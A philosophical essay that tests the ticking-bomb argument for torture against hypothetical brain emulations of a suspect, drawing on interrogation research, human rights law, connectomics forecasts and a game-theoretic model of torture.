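# The ticking-bomb argument for torture, applied to copies of a suspect's mind

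## The ticking-bomb argument and the idea of copying a suspect

According to the ticking-bomb argument, torture is justified when it is the only way to learn, in time, how to stop an imminent attack on many people. In the usual version, the police are holding a man who has hidden a bomb in a crowded city. It will go off in a few hours, he won't say where it is, and the police have no other way of finding it. Many people who think torture is wrong hesitate to say that the police should let the bomb explode. Defenders of the argument start from that hesitation. They reason that if torture is permissible here, the ban on it has at least one exception, and the only question left is how wide the exception should be.

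Philosophers call this interrogational torture, meaning torture used to obtain information, and keep it apart from torture used to punish, to terrorise or to force a confession. The story goes by quickly, and a listener can accept it without noticing how many separate claims it contains. There are six:

1. An attack is imminent.
2. The detainee knows how to stop it.
3. Only torture will make him tell.
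4. His answer will be true and will arrive in time.
5. His suffering is a lesser evil than the deaths.
6. He is responsible for the threat.

The conclusion is that his interrogators may torture him.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims that the storyteller stipulates. A real interrogator would only suspect that an attack is coming and that this man knows about it, and would have to hope that he tells the truth soon enough. Historical cases only loosely resemble one in which all four premises hold at once. Premise 5 is a moral weighing. Premise 6 is easy to overlook because the weighing seems enough to justify the torture without it. But if only the numbers counted, the police would be equally justified in torturing the bomber's young daughter in front of him if that would make him talk, and few defenders of the argument want to accept that. They say the police may hurt him and not her because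 he is responsible for the bomb.

### From Bentham's manuscript to September 2001

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall), wrote down the essentials of the ticking-bomb argument in May 1804, in a manuscript headed "Means of extraction for extraordinary occasions". In his example, which has no bomb, criminals are torturing a hundred innocent people in a hidden place, and the authorities hold one criminal who knows where but refuses to tell them. Bentham thought that nobody who considered the matter attentively could object to torturing this criminal to rescue the hundred. He had also defended torture in drafts of the late 1770s, but with a much weaker example. In 1804 he added the imbalance in numbers, the emergency that leaves no time for the courts, and an answer that the authorities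 can check by looking for the hundred people. He pointed to Ireland, where British forces had put down a rebellion in 1798, for real cases not far from his imagined one.

In the earlier drafts, for urgent cases, Bentham favoured methods of torture that leave as little pain as possible once they stop. Restoring a copied mind to its state before the torture takes that preference about as far as it can go.

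Bentham never published the manuscript. Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960), set during the Algerian War, did much more to popularise the case. In the novel, a hardened terrorist reveals where the bombs are soon after the torture starts. Philosophers took up the case in the following decade. In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), the American philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a politician who comes to power during a long colonial war and must decide whether to authorise the torture of a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the capital. The politician gives the order, though he still believes torture is always wrong. Walzer was interested in the guilt that remains when a leader does what the city needs but commits a crime he should answer for.

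Henry Shue's essay "Torture" (1978) mostly opposes the practice. Shue argued that torture is in one respect worse than killing in battle, because the torturer attacks someone who is already defenceless. Yet he considered a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear device in Paris, and could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that one. He also warned against drawing general lessons from such an artificial example. Both men accepted that torture could be permissible in such a case, but neither thought this showed that a state should prepare to torture.

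After the attacks of September 2001, American lawyers drew practical conclusions from the argument. Alan Dershowitz of Harvard proposed that judges issue warrants for torture, and in 2002 the Justice Department produced the Bybee memorandum, which interpreted the crime of torture very narrowly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, traces much of the rationale for harsh interrogation since then to little more than a footnote from Bentham. The footnote, published in 1973 by the scholars W. L. and P. E. Twining, quoted three sentences from Bentham's 1804 manuscript, and Dershowitz made heavy use of them.

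### What the law calls torture

The first article of the United Nations Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating, coercing or discriminating. A public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, must inflict it, instigate it, consent to it or let it happen. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

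The actions of the police in the ticking-bomb story meet every part of this definition. It includes mental suffering, so the victim doesn't need a body. (Bentham's definition covered only pain of body, so on his terms an interrogator could not torture a mind that had no real or simulated body.) The article also allows for the information to come from the victim "or a third person", which would cover hurting a copy so that the man himself gives in. Applying the article in these ways assumes that a copy is "a person" within its meaning. The states that adopted the text in 1984 were legislating for human beings, and Bentham, Walzer and Shue were also writing about human beings, so applying the text or their arguments to copies extends them beyond their original subject.

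### Emulation and the five operations

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to have that person's memories and to think and respond as they would. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", for example, the police get a confession from a digital copy of a suspect.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would find the memory or report that there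 isn't one. Similarly, a language model trained on a bomber's messages could name a street, but an interrogator couldn't rely on the answer. An emulation would remember carrying the bomb there, provided that the man did carry it and was scanned afterwards.

The first of five operations that matter for the argument is scanning. The original is the suspect whose brain supplies the data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers would record the activity of the living brain and afterwards map its structure. To map it, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice, and use software to trace every nerve cell from slice to slice, with people correcting the software's mistakes. They can map only a dead brain this way. Police who scanned a suspect by present methods would therefore have to kill him, and his death would weigh against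 them in premise 5. The thought experiment needs a scan that leaves the original alive, or a suspect who is already dead.

An emulation consists of data on which cells connect, how strongly, and what state each cell is in at a given moment. Anyone with this data and enough computers can run many copies of the emulation. The copies start out alike and diverge as soon as different things happen to them. Ten interrogators could each put a different set of questions to a separate copy of the suspect at the same time.

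The interrogators could also change the copy's speed, within the limits of the hardware. So far, hardware can run models of human size only slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on more than 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, police with one day left would get about 12 to 22 minutes of conversation out of a copy. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through about two years and nine months in the same day, and a human interrogator couldn't keep up with it.

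Resetting a copy returns it to an earlier saved state, so it remembers nothing since then. If the interrogators hurt a copy and failed, they could reset it and begin again with someone who doesn't know they have tried before. Deleting a copy ends it without restoring an earlier state, which leaves nobody to question unless other copies are running. No human emulation exists, so nobody has done either, but both would be possible because an emulation is stored data.

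### How far off this is

Researchers know the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, better than any other animal. They published a map of its wiring, or connectome, in 1986 and have made about ten more since. Computer models now reproduce some of its basic behaviour. Even so, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes using the worm for a first actual attempt at building a brain model up from molecular measurements.

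A map of a female fruit fly's brain, finished in 2024, has 139,255 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the whole central nervous system of a male. That map has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

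A map of a brain's connections is not enough to simulate the brain, and claims about "uploaded" animals tend to blur this. In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what researchers measure in such work from what they assume, using as its example a fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024. The group took from the map only which cells connect and at how many points. Another model estimated the chemical type of each connection, and the group gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Even so, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 predictions,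 mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments. But predicting that a fly will extend its proboscis for sugar falls far short of recovering something that one particular fly has learned.

Researchers have reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. They have also run much larger models that are not based on a complete wiring map. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

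The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see single synapses, the contacts between neurons, is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Surgeons had removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included 104 that experts had checked, at more than three and a half hours per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a whole human brain in ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. They also expect that nobody will ever record every neuron of a living human brain at once. Whoever builds a human emulation would therefore have to work out what each cell does from its shape and chemistry, which is an unsolved problem even in small animals.

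The problem is worst for the suspect's memory of the hiding place, which is what an interrogator wants. Троицкий вариант — Наука notes that a wiring map does not record how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes with learning, and the brain stores such a memory through learning. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* similarly notes, in discussing an American company called Nectome that wants to preserve brains for later reconstruction, that knowing the connections is not the same as knowing how memories work.

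Models of particular living people's brains exist, but they are far less detailed. Inc. Russia reports that an international team has built 6,986 of them from MRI scans, each made of 90 connected regions and tuned to match the person's resting brain activity. They may help to explain dementia, but nobody could question one about the location of a bomb. Stanford has announced a more ambitious "digital twin" of the human brain. Scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for it, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible or useful.

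Forecasts put full human emulation decades away. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave three to eight years for the fly and the larval zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human being. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a similar figure for humans. The two estimates are not independent, because both draw on people who worked on the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which covers a separate review in a *Nature* journal, gives no date for humans and describes a full map of the synapses as far beyond what is currently technically or economically feasible.

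No police force will face this choice soon, then. The thought experiment needs only that emulation be possible, and it is worth running because copying may strengthen some of the six premises and defeat others. Questioning several copies separately might make a true answer easier to recognise, and resetting them might seem to reduce the suffering that premise 5 has to weigh. But people who can rebuild a man's memories in a computer may not need to hurt anyone to learn what he knows, and the copy being interrogated has never planted a bomb.

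## Whether pain would still be needed

The claim that only torture will make the suspect talk rests mostly on the claim that the attack is imminent. Most defenders of the argument accept that other methods can make a prisoner talk, but they think those methods take days or weeks and the police have only hours. If the police already had an emulation of the suspect and could run it fast enough, it would live through those weeks in minutes, and they would have time to use the slower methods.

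### Getting a copy in time

Suppose the police arrest a man in the morning, his bomb will go off that night, and nobody has ever scanned his brain. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated how long it would take to photograph a human brain finely enough to identify every synapse, given $100 million worth of microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes would take 1,667 years, and a newer technique, which swells the tissue in a gel and photographs it under thin sheets of laser light, would take 34. The lower figure is a best case, because it assumes more swelling than the instrument's builders had tried and no damage to the tissue. To finish in one day with the newer technique, the police would need about four million microscopes, costing more than a trillion dollars. They would still have to trace the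 cells in the photographs, which Collins and colleagues consider a bigger bottleneck than taking them.

Asimov Press describes a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which is about 2,400 times smaller than a human one, would take up to 17 years and cost many billions of dollars. It thinks recent inventions could reduce this to about five years and $100 million. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives a longer estimate for the mouse, another 10 to 15 years.

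A thought experiment can grant the police a scanner that works in an hour. If the scan destroys the suspect's brain and the emulation then fails, they have lost the only person who knows where the bomb is. They would also need more than a wiring map of his brain. Davy Deng, one of the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal while it behaves, so the police would have to study the suspect's brain while he is alive and active before they cut it up.

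A copy would be ready in time only if somebody had scanned the suspect before the emergency or if he already lived as an emulation. If scanning destroys the brain, it kills the biological person, so any suspect in custody who has copies is an emulation himself. If scanning leaves the brain intact, what the copy knows depends on the date of the scan. A copy from a hospital scan two years ago would know nothing about a bomb that the man planted on Tuesday. Torturing it would be pointless, but talking to it might help, because it knows the man's habits and his part of the city and could probably guess better than a detective where he would hide something.

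A suspect who already lived as an emulation would be easier to copy. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. Police could look for the copy saved just after the suspect planted the bomb. Hanson thinks archives would help the law establish what somebody knew and intended. He also thinks most emulations would guard their copies closely, because a thief could enslave or torture a copy or learn its secrets. A bomber would have more reason than most emulations to delete his archive copies.

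Police without a scan might turn to a language model trained on the suspect's messages, but a model built only from records cannot contain a fact he kept out of all of them. The largest brain simulations would not help either. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a human-sized brain model with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived it from MRI data, which do not show individual synapses. To save memory, their program regenerates the connections by a fixed procedure when it needs them instead of storing them, so the connections hold nothing that a particular person has learned.

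### Three weeks in half an hour

Hanson expects emulations typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a copy would have 500 hours, or almost 21 days, in 30 minutes of ordinary time. An interviewer who talked with the copy for five hours a day would have about a hundred hours with him. The last five minutes before the explosion would give them three and a half days.

Present hardware is far too slow to reach Hanson's figure. Going by the timings in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the human-sized model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors would have to run 65,000 times faster to reach it. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the bottleneck is memory and communication, not calculation. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, for example, the messages that carry nerve signals between processors average 357 bytes, while network links typically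 approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes.

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed. If engineers could run one copy at 1,000 times human speed, it would then cost about as much as 1,000 copies at normal speed, but the police would get much more from it. In half an hour, the fast copy would experience about three weeks, which is enough time for a man who needs two weeks to start trusting someone. The slow copies would each experience only the half hour.

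If the copy ran 1,000 times faster than a human, an officer who took five seconds to ask a question would keep it waiting for what felt like 83 minutes, so the police would need emulated officers or a computer program that could do the job. The bomb squad would still move at normal speed. If it needs twenty minutes to reach the place the copy names, the questioning has to end at least twenty minutes before the deadline.

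A defender of torture can answer by stipulating a man who will hold out for three weeks against everything except pain. Storytellers may stipulate what they like. But in the original story the short deadline explained why only torture would do, and with three weeks available the claim needs evidence of its own. Somebody has to show that this man would resist patient questioning and would then give way to pain. (Speed gives a torturer three weeks too, which may make it more likely that torture would work. It does nothing to show that only torture would.)

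### Patient questioning

Ordinary interviewing requires the least advanced technology. It needs a copy of the suspect that can hold a conversation, a simulated room that does not distress him, and an interviewer who runs at his speed. It does not require anyone to understand how his brain stores information.

The current international standard is the Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering, which a group of experts completed in 2021. People usually call them the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture who had asked for such a standard in 2016. An interviewer who follows them prepares carefully, builds rapport, asks open questions and keeps an open mind. The suspect keeps his rights to silence and a lawyer throughout.

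The Principles draw on research into real interrogations. Laurence Alison and colleagues, in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), analysed 288 hours of video from police interviews with people later convicted of terrorist offences. Suspects cooperated more and gave more useful information when interviewers showed empathy and accepted that suspects could choose whether to talk. Interviewers who were even slightly hostile or overbearing tended to get less information. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, in *Interviewing High Value Detainees* (2014), asked practitioners and detainees about interviews they had taken part in, and found that detainees disclosed information earlier when the interviewer had built rapport.

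This is decent evidence that terrorists talk to people who treat them well, but it is weaker evidence about the ticking-bomb case. Neither study assigned suspects to interviewers at random, so a suspect who was ready to talk may have led his interviewer to treat him better. The police in the videos were not torturing anyone, so Alison and colleagues could compare rapport only with lawful harshness. An interviewer who really lets the suspect choose whether to talk will sometimes get nothing, no matter how many weeks he has.

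Applying these findings to a copy is an extrapolation, and the copy is in an unusual position. An honest interviewer has to tell him that he is a copy and that another man will serve the sentence. That might make him more willing to talk, or it might remove his last reason to bargain. The interviewer can offer him little except to keep him running, and that offer is hard to distinguish from a threat because he knows the police can delete him.

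Resetting makes the method stronger and less honest. The police could try a different opening conversation on each of a hundred fresh copies, then use the one that works. The last copy would feel that he had freely decided to talk to a sympathetic officer, when in fact the police had searched for words that he in particular does not resist.

### A scene in which the danger is over

A copy might also talk because he thinks there is no longer anything to protect. Interrogators could wake him in a simulation of a friend's flat, set a week after the planned attack. The television shows the damage, his accomplices are celebrating, and one of them asks him where he put the bomb.

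To deceive the copy, the police need a whole simulated world, good enough to fool somebody who knows the real one. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that to give an emulation a body, programmers have to translate light, sound and signals from the body, such as hormones, into brain activity, and turn the resulting brain activity back into speech and movement. Researchers do not yet do this routinely, even for models of small animals. Somebody also has to play the suspect's accomplices. Hanson thinks that intelligent artificial characters would usually cost too much even in a society of emulations, so emulated officers would have to play the accomplices, and would need to know how they talk.

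The scene also has to follow on from the copy's last memory. If the police scanned him in custody, he remembers the arrest, and somebody has to explain how he got out. An archive from the evening before the arrest would avoid this problem. The police could reset him after every mistake and stage the scene again, though a copy in such a strange situation may well suspect a simulation anyway.

Whether the method is painless depends on the script. A bomber who believes that his attack succeeded may be happy. But if the script includes his brother's fictional death in the blast, the police are causing him real pain.

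### Reading the memory directly

If investigators could read the bomb's hiding place directly from the stored data, they would not have to run the copy, and there would be nobody there to suffer. The ticking-bomb argument would then involve no suffering to weigh against the deaths.

This method assumes the most, because to read out a memory, investigators would have to know how this man's brain represents a particular cellar in a particular street. An emulation can work without anybody understanding it. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains, told the McGovern Institute that nobody has even a list of all the circuits in the human brain. Hanson's forecast also assumes that emulations arrive while brains are still poorly understood. His emulations can read only the surface of each other's minds, by setting an area of one brain to the same state as the matching area of another.

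Surface reading might be enough for an interrogator. A suspect can refuse to say where the bomb is, but he will find it hard not to think of the place when asked. If an officer could read that thought as it came up, he would learn the location even if the suspect said nothing.

Recognition may be even easier to detect. Investigators could show the copy photographs of the city and look for differences in brain activity between places he knows and places he doesn't. They could first calibrate the test using his own street and towns he has never visited. In an emulation they can record every simulated neuron, whereas a doctor recording a living patient's brain through the skull gets blurred signals. At two seconds each, 10,000 photographs would take the copy about five and a half hours, which is 20 seconds of real time if he runs at 1,000 times human speed. The test would produce a list of familiar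 places, most of them unrelated to the bomb, which the police would still have to search. Nobody has done this with an emulation, but it requires much less than reading a memory.

### What happens in "White Christmas"

In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" (2014), isolation and deception produce a confession, and nobody inflicts physical pain. Joe Potter, whom the police suspect of murder, refuses to speak, so they copy his mind and put the copy in a snowbound cabin without telling it what it is. With it is Matt, who is secretly working for the police to escape prison himself. By the men's own account, they have shared the cabin for five years and barely spoken, though almost no time has passed in the outside world. Moritz College of Law's *The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror’s White Christmas* instead says the copy spends four years alone before Matt arrives.

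On Christmas Day Matt talks about the worst things he has done, and Joe begins to talk about himself. The cabin gradually turns into the house where Joe killed his former fiancée's father. He confesses to the killing and to leaving a little girl alone in the house. She went out to look for help and froze to death. The police then tell the real Joe that his silence no longer matters. Whether a court could use such a confession is a separate question.

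Much of this resembles ordinary rapport-building, except that Matt lies about who he is and where they are. According to Moritz College of Law, Matt's stories lead the copy to think that the cabin is Hell and he is there as punishment, and the copy's confession is the product of psychological torture.

That judgement is easier to defend given what the years alone do to people in the episode. In an earlier scene, Matt's job is to train copies to run their owners' homes. When the copy of a woman called Greta refuses, he puts her through six months with nothing to do, in a few seconds of real time, and she gives in. Although nobody has touched her, she obeys because she cannot bear any more, and pain makes people obey in the same way.

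The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules (2015), which cover human prisoners, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that limit in under 22 minutes. Years of solitude imposed to make someone talk could easily count as severe mental suffering under the Convention against Torture. The police have no practical excuse for leaving a copy alone that long, because they can pause it whenever nobody is talking to it.

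So "White Christmas" is a poor example of a painless interrogation, though one can imagine a better version that keeps the conversation and omits the years of simulated confinement. Because the episode is fiction, it cannot show that this version would work. Its police also have an easier task than interrogators in the ticking-bomb case, because they have no deadline and want an admission of guilt. Joe is haunted by what he did, and remorse can make a man confess. A committed bomber may feel no remorse, especially before the bomb has gone off.

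### When the painless method is also unlawful

Opponents of torture may also have reason to object to interrogation methods that cause no pain. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India considered police use of the polygraph, narcoanalysis and a brain test on suspects without their consent. In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects a drug that lowers the suspect's inhibitions, and investigators question him while he is drowsy. In the brain test, an examiner records electrical activity through the scalp and looks for signs that the suspect recognises details of the crime. The photograph test on a copy would be a far more powerful version of this brain test.

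The court held that the police may not use any of these techniques on people without their consent, because doing so violates the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty, which in its view protects the privacy of a person's mind. It also called their forced use cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Defenders had called the techniques a softer alternative to beating suspects. The court found this reasoning circular, because it replaces one kind of improper conduct with another.

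International law may also lead to the same result. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought without exceptions, even in an emergency. In his 2021 report to the General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them, and not having others impermissibly alter them. Reading a suspect's memory by force looks like a plain breach of the first of these. But the report does not bind states, and courts have hardly begun to say what the right covers. Someone could argue that it protects a suspect's convictions but not factual knowledge, such as a street address.

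Both the Indian judges and Shaheed had human beings in mind, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to copies. Whether or not the copy is a person, the police are taking something that the original suspect has chosen to keep to himself, so he has grounds for complaint. If the copy is a person, they are also forcing open the copy's mind.

None of this restores the claim that only torture will work. The law forbids an officer to hurt a suspect as well as to read the suspect's memory, so he cannot use the ban on reading memory to argue that he has to hurt the suspect. If he means to break the law and plead necessity, he has to choose the least harmful method that would work, and that will rarely be inflicting pain.

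A defender of the ticking-bomb argument could accept that pain is no longer needed and argue instead that the police may read a suspect's mind against his will to save a city. Many people who would never agree to torture might agree to that, and opponents would have to explain why it is wrong without appealing to pain.

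## Whether the copies' answers could be trusted

An interrogator who uses pain still needs a suspect who knows where the bomb is and will tell the truth about it. According to *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009), the economist Roger Koppl argued that torture produces reliable information only if the investigators can recognise the truth when they hear it and can make a believable promise to stop once the suspect has told it. Koppl thought that torture does not meet these conditions in practice.

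In the ticking-bomb story, the police can check an answer by driving to the address and looking, but every false address takes up time. If a search takes twenty minutes and the bomb will go off in two hours, they can search six places. With several copies of the suspect, they could compare answers before sending anybody out.

### The evidence on human beings

The largest modern study concerns the CIA's secret detention programme after September 2001, in which interrogators used waterboarding, prolonged sleep deprivation and other methods the agency called enhanced interrogation techniques. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. The staff counted at least 119 detainees and found that interrogators had used the techniques on 39 of them, seven of whom gave no intelligence in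 CIA custody. The staff also traced when and from whom the CIA had received the information behind the 20 successes it cited most often, and they rejected all 20 claims. In some cases the information had nothing to do with the success, and in others the CIA already had it or the detainee had given it before anyone used the techniques on him.

In its reply, the CIA admitted serious failings in running the programme. It maintained that detainees had given valuable information after interrogators used the techniques, but took no position on whether other methods would have obtained it, and called that question unanswerable. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum of scholars, Austin Long re-examined several of the committee's cases and argued that its critique was flawed. The committee's staff had worked from documents and had not interviewed the officers involved. Those documents can show that a particular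 claim of success was false, but not what a detainee would have told an interrogator who had never hurt him.

Fuller records survive from the Spanish Inquisition, whose clerks wrote down what prisoners said under torture. The political scientist Ron Hassner examined its archives in *The Cost of Torture* (2020). One manuscript covers 1,046 cases from the tribunal in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. The inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects, and 29% of the 123 confessed, according to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post about the article. Among the suspects they did not torture, 42% confessed. The inquisitors used torture on prisoners who had already refused to talk, so the difference does not show that torture makes people less likely to confess.

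Hassner found that prisoners under torture and witnesses who had not been tortured gave corresponding accounts of collaborators, places and events. *Anatomy of Torture* (Hassner 2022) follows twelve members of a secret Jewish community in Mexico through their trials. The court tortured people only late in the process, and learned no new names from it. Violante Rodríguez, for example, spent nine months in prison without naming anyone. In January 1596 the inquisitors gave her three turns of the rope, and she incriminated five people, including her daughter.

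Hassner concludes from such cases that torture can extract true information that a prisoner would otherwise have withheld, but slowly and in fragments. In the abstract of his article on American interrogations, on the website *Intelligence and Interrogation*, he similarly concludes that torture produced some useful intelligence, often modest and often misleading. The inquisitors had years to confirm what other witnesses had told them, whereas the police in the ticking-bomb story want a new fact within hours. It is also uncertain how much of the testimony was true, because the inquisitors could test most of it only against other testimony. The Church had published lists of the practices it wanted people to report, so witnesses could agree on details that none of them had seen.

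The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues in *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015) that torture damages the memory the interrogator is trying to reach. According to the summary of his case in *The wrongs, harms, and ineffectiveness of torture* (Al-Rodhan, 2022), extreme stress affects the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which people need to recall events and make decisions. Long sleep deprivation does similar harm and can cause hallucinations. Torturers also tend to pause when a prisoner starts to speak, so he learns that talking brings relief, whether or not what he says is true.

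Much of the human research behind such claims uses volunteers under far milder stress than torture. In one of the harsher experiments, the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and colleagues tested more than 500 soldiers at an American military survival school. About 30% could pick their interrogator out of a live line-up after a rough interrogation, compared with about 60% after a gentler one. But the soldiers formed this memory under stress, whereas a bomber learns where the bomb is hidden before the interrogation, probably while calmer.

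A faithful emulation would have as much trouble thinking clearly while in pain as the suspect would, and would learn just as quickly that talking brings relief. Damage that builds up over weeks would be less of a problem for the police, because each reset would remove it.

Hassner complains that both sides claim to know whether torture works better than the alternatives, although nobody has run the experiment. With copies, the police could run it by starting two from the same saved state, torturing one and talking to the other, then repeating this with a hundred pairs. They would learn which method worked better on the suspect, but they would have to torture a hundred copies.

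### Two promises an interrogator cannot keep

Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, model torture as a game between an interrogator and a suspect who may or may not have information the interrogator can verify, such as the addresses of several bombs. In each round the interrogator demands some of the information under threat of torture, and the suspect either hands it over or is tortured. A round of torture harms the suspect by an amount D, measured in the same units as the information. It burdens the interrogator by an amount c, which may stand for moral revulsion, fear of prosecution, or time he could have spent on another prisoner.

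Suppose first that the interrogator can commit to a plan. He demands information worth y, and will torture the suspect for y/D rounds if he does not get it, where D is the suspect's loss from each round. A suspect who knows the information gains nothing by holding out, so he talks at once. If p is the chance that the suspect knows, and c is the interrogator's own loss from each round, the interrogator's expected gain is y × (p − (1 − p) × c/D). If p is 50% and D is twice c, that is a quarter of y. Under this plan the interrogator tortures only people who know nothing, because everyone else has talked, and the threat works only if he is willing to do this.

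A real interrogator can change his mind at any time. Once the suspect gives up one address, the interrogator knows he has the right man. If saving lives justified torture to get the first address, it also justifies torture to get the next. A suspect who foresees this has good reason not to start talking. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual that tells members to keep silent because giving a little information only brings more torture.

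The longer a suspect stays silent, the less likely it seems that he knows anything. If a man who knows would talk in a given round with probability q, a suspect's silence lowers the chance that he knows from p to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). If p starts at 50% and q is 60%, the chance falls to 29% after one silent round and 14% after two. In the example, one last round of torture is worthwhile only if the chance is at least c/(D + c), which is one in three. So with two rounds left, the interrogator cannot expect a man who knows to talk in the first round with a probability above 50%. If the probability were higher, silence would bring the chance below one in three and the interrogator would stop, so the man would do better to say nothing.

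Baliga and Ely prove that this limits the number of rounds, however many lives the information would save. In the example the limit is six, so the interrogation can last six days if each round takes a day, but only six minutes if each takes a minute. The more often the interrogator can reconsider, the less he can extract, and if he can reconsider continuously he gets nothing.

In the model, a ticking bomb lowers the value of torture further. Only the deadline gives the suspect a reason to believe that the torture will end, so the interrogator has to wait until little time is left before he starts. If the secret is a single fact that is useless unless complete, such as the combination that disarms the bomb, a suspect who cares more about the secret than about one more round of pain will refuse to reveal it in the last round. The interrogator foresees this and does not torture him in that round.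 The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so the interrogator does not torture him at all.

In the model, a person calmly weighs pain against other things. Severe pain can destroy that calm, and some of the Inquisition's prisoners gave in quickly under torture after holding out for years in prison. So the model is more convincing for a disciplined fanatic than for a terrified man.

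### Promises made to a copy

The police could try to make their promise to stop believable by offering to delete the copy as soon as they find the bomb, since nobody can torture a deleted copy. But they would still have the saved state they started it from, and they would know from the confession that every copy started from that state knows the secret. If they also want the names of his accomplices, they can start another copy and torture it. A copy that cares what happens to the others therefore has the same reason to stay silent as a man who expects more torture himself.

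The copy cannot check any of this, because it sees and hears only what the police give it. Hanson describes a method that emulations might use to vouch for secrets. Two temporary copies go into a sealed "safe", one shows the other its evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. In principle, a copy of the suspect could inspect the interrogation software this way and confirm that it stops after a confession. But the answer would reach the suspect through police computers, so he would still have to trust the police.

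Resetting the copy does little to make the threat to continue after silence more believable. The copy forgets ten silent runs, but the interrogator remembers them and grows more doubtful that the suspect knows anything. The interrogator's cost, c, could become very small, however, if he believes that a reset undoes the harm or if he leaves the work to a program. If c were a hundredth of D, one more round would seem worthwhile to him even if the chance that the suspect knew was only about 1%. His threat would then be believable, but only because he was willing to torture copies of a man who almost certainly knew nothing.

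Baliga and Ely consider a similar remedy, handing the torture to a specialist who enjoys it. He will keep going if the suspect stays silent, but he also has no wish to stop when the suspect has nothing more to tell. His employer can also dismiss him as soon as the torture looks pointless, just as the police can switch off a program.

Running the copy fast both helps and hurts the interrogator. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy lives through almost 17 hours in one minute. A human interrogator who needs a minute to decide whether to go on has in effect committed himself to 17 hours of torture at a stretch, and long commitments make torture effective in the model. (An emulated interrogator running at the copy's speed could reconsider as often as before.) But speed also hurts the interrogator because it makes the deadline further away for the copy. With half an hour left, a human prisoner can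 hope that there is no time for many more demands, while the copy still has three weeks of them ahead.

The model assumes that both players remember all earlier rounds, but a copy cannot tell whether this is its first run or its thousandth. It might reason that the police are about to give up, or that another copy has already talked and there is nothing left to protect.

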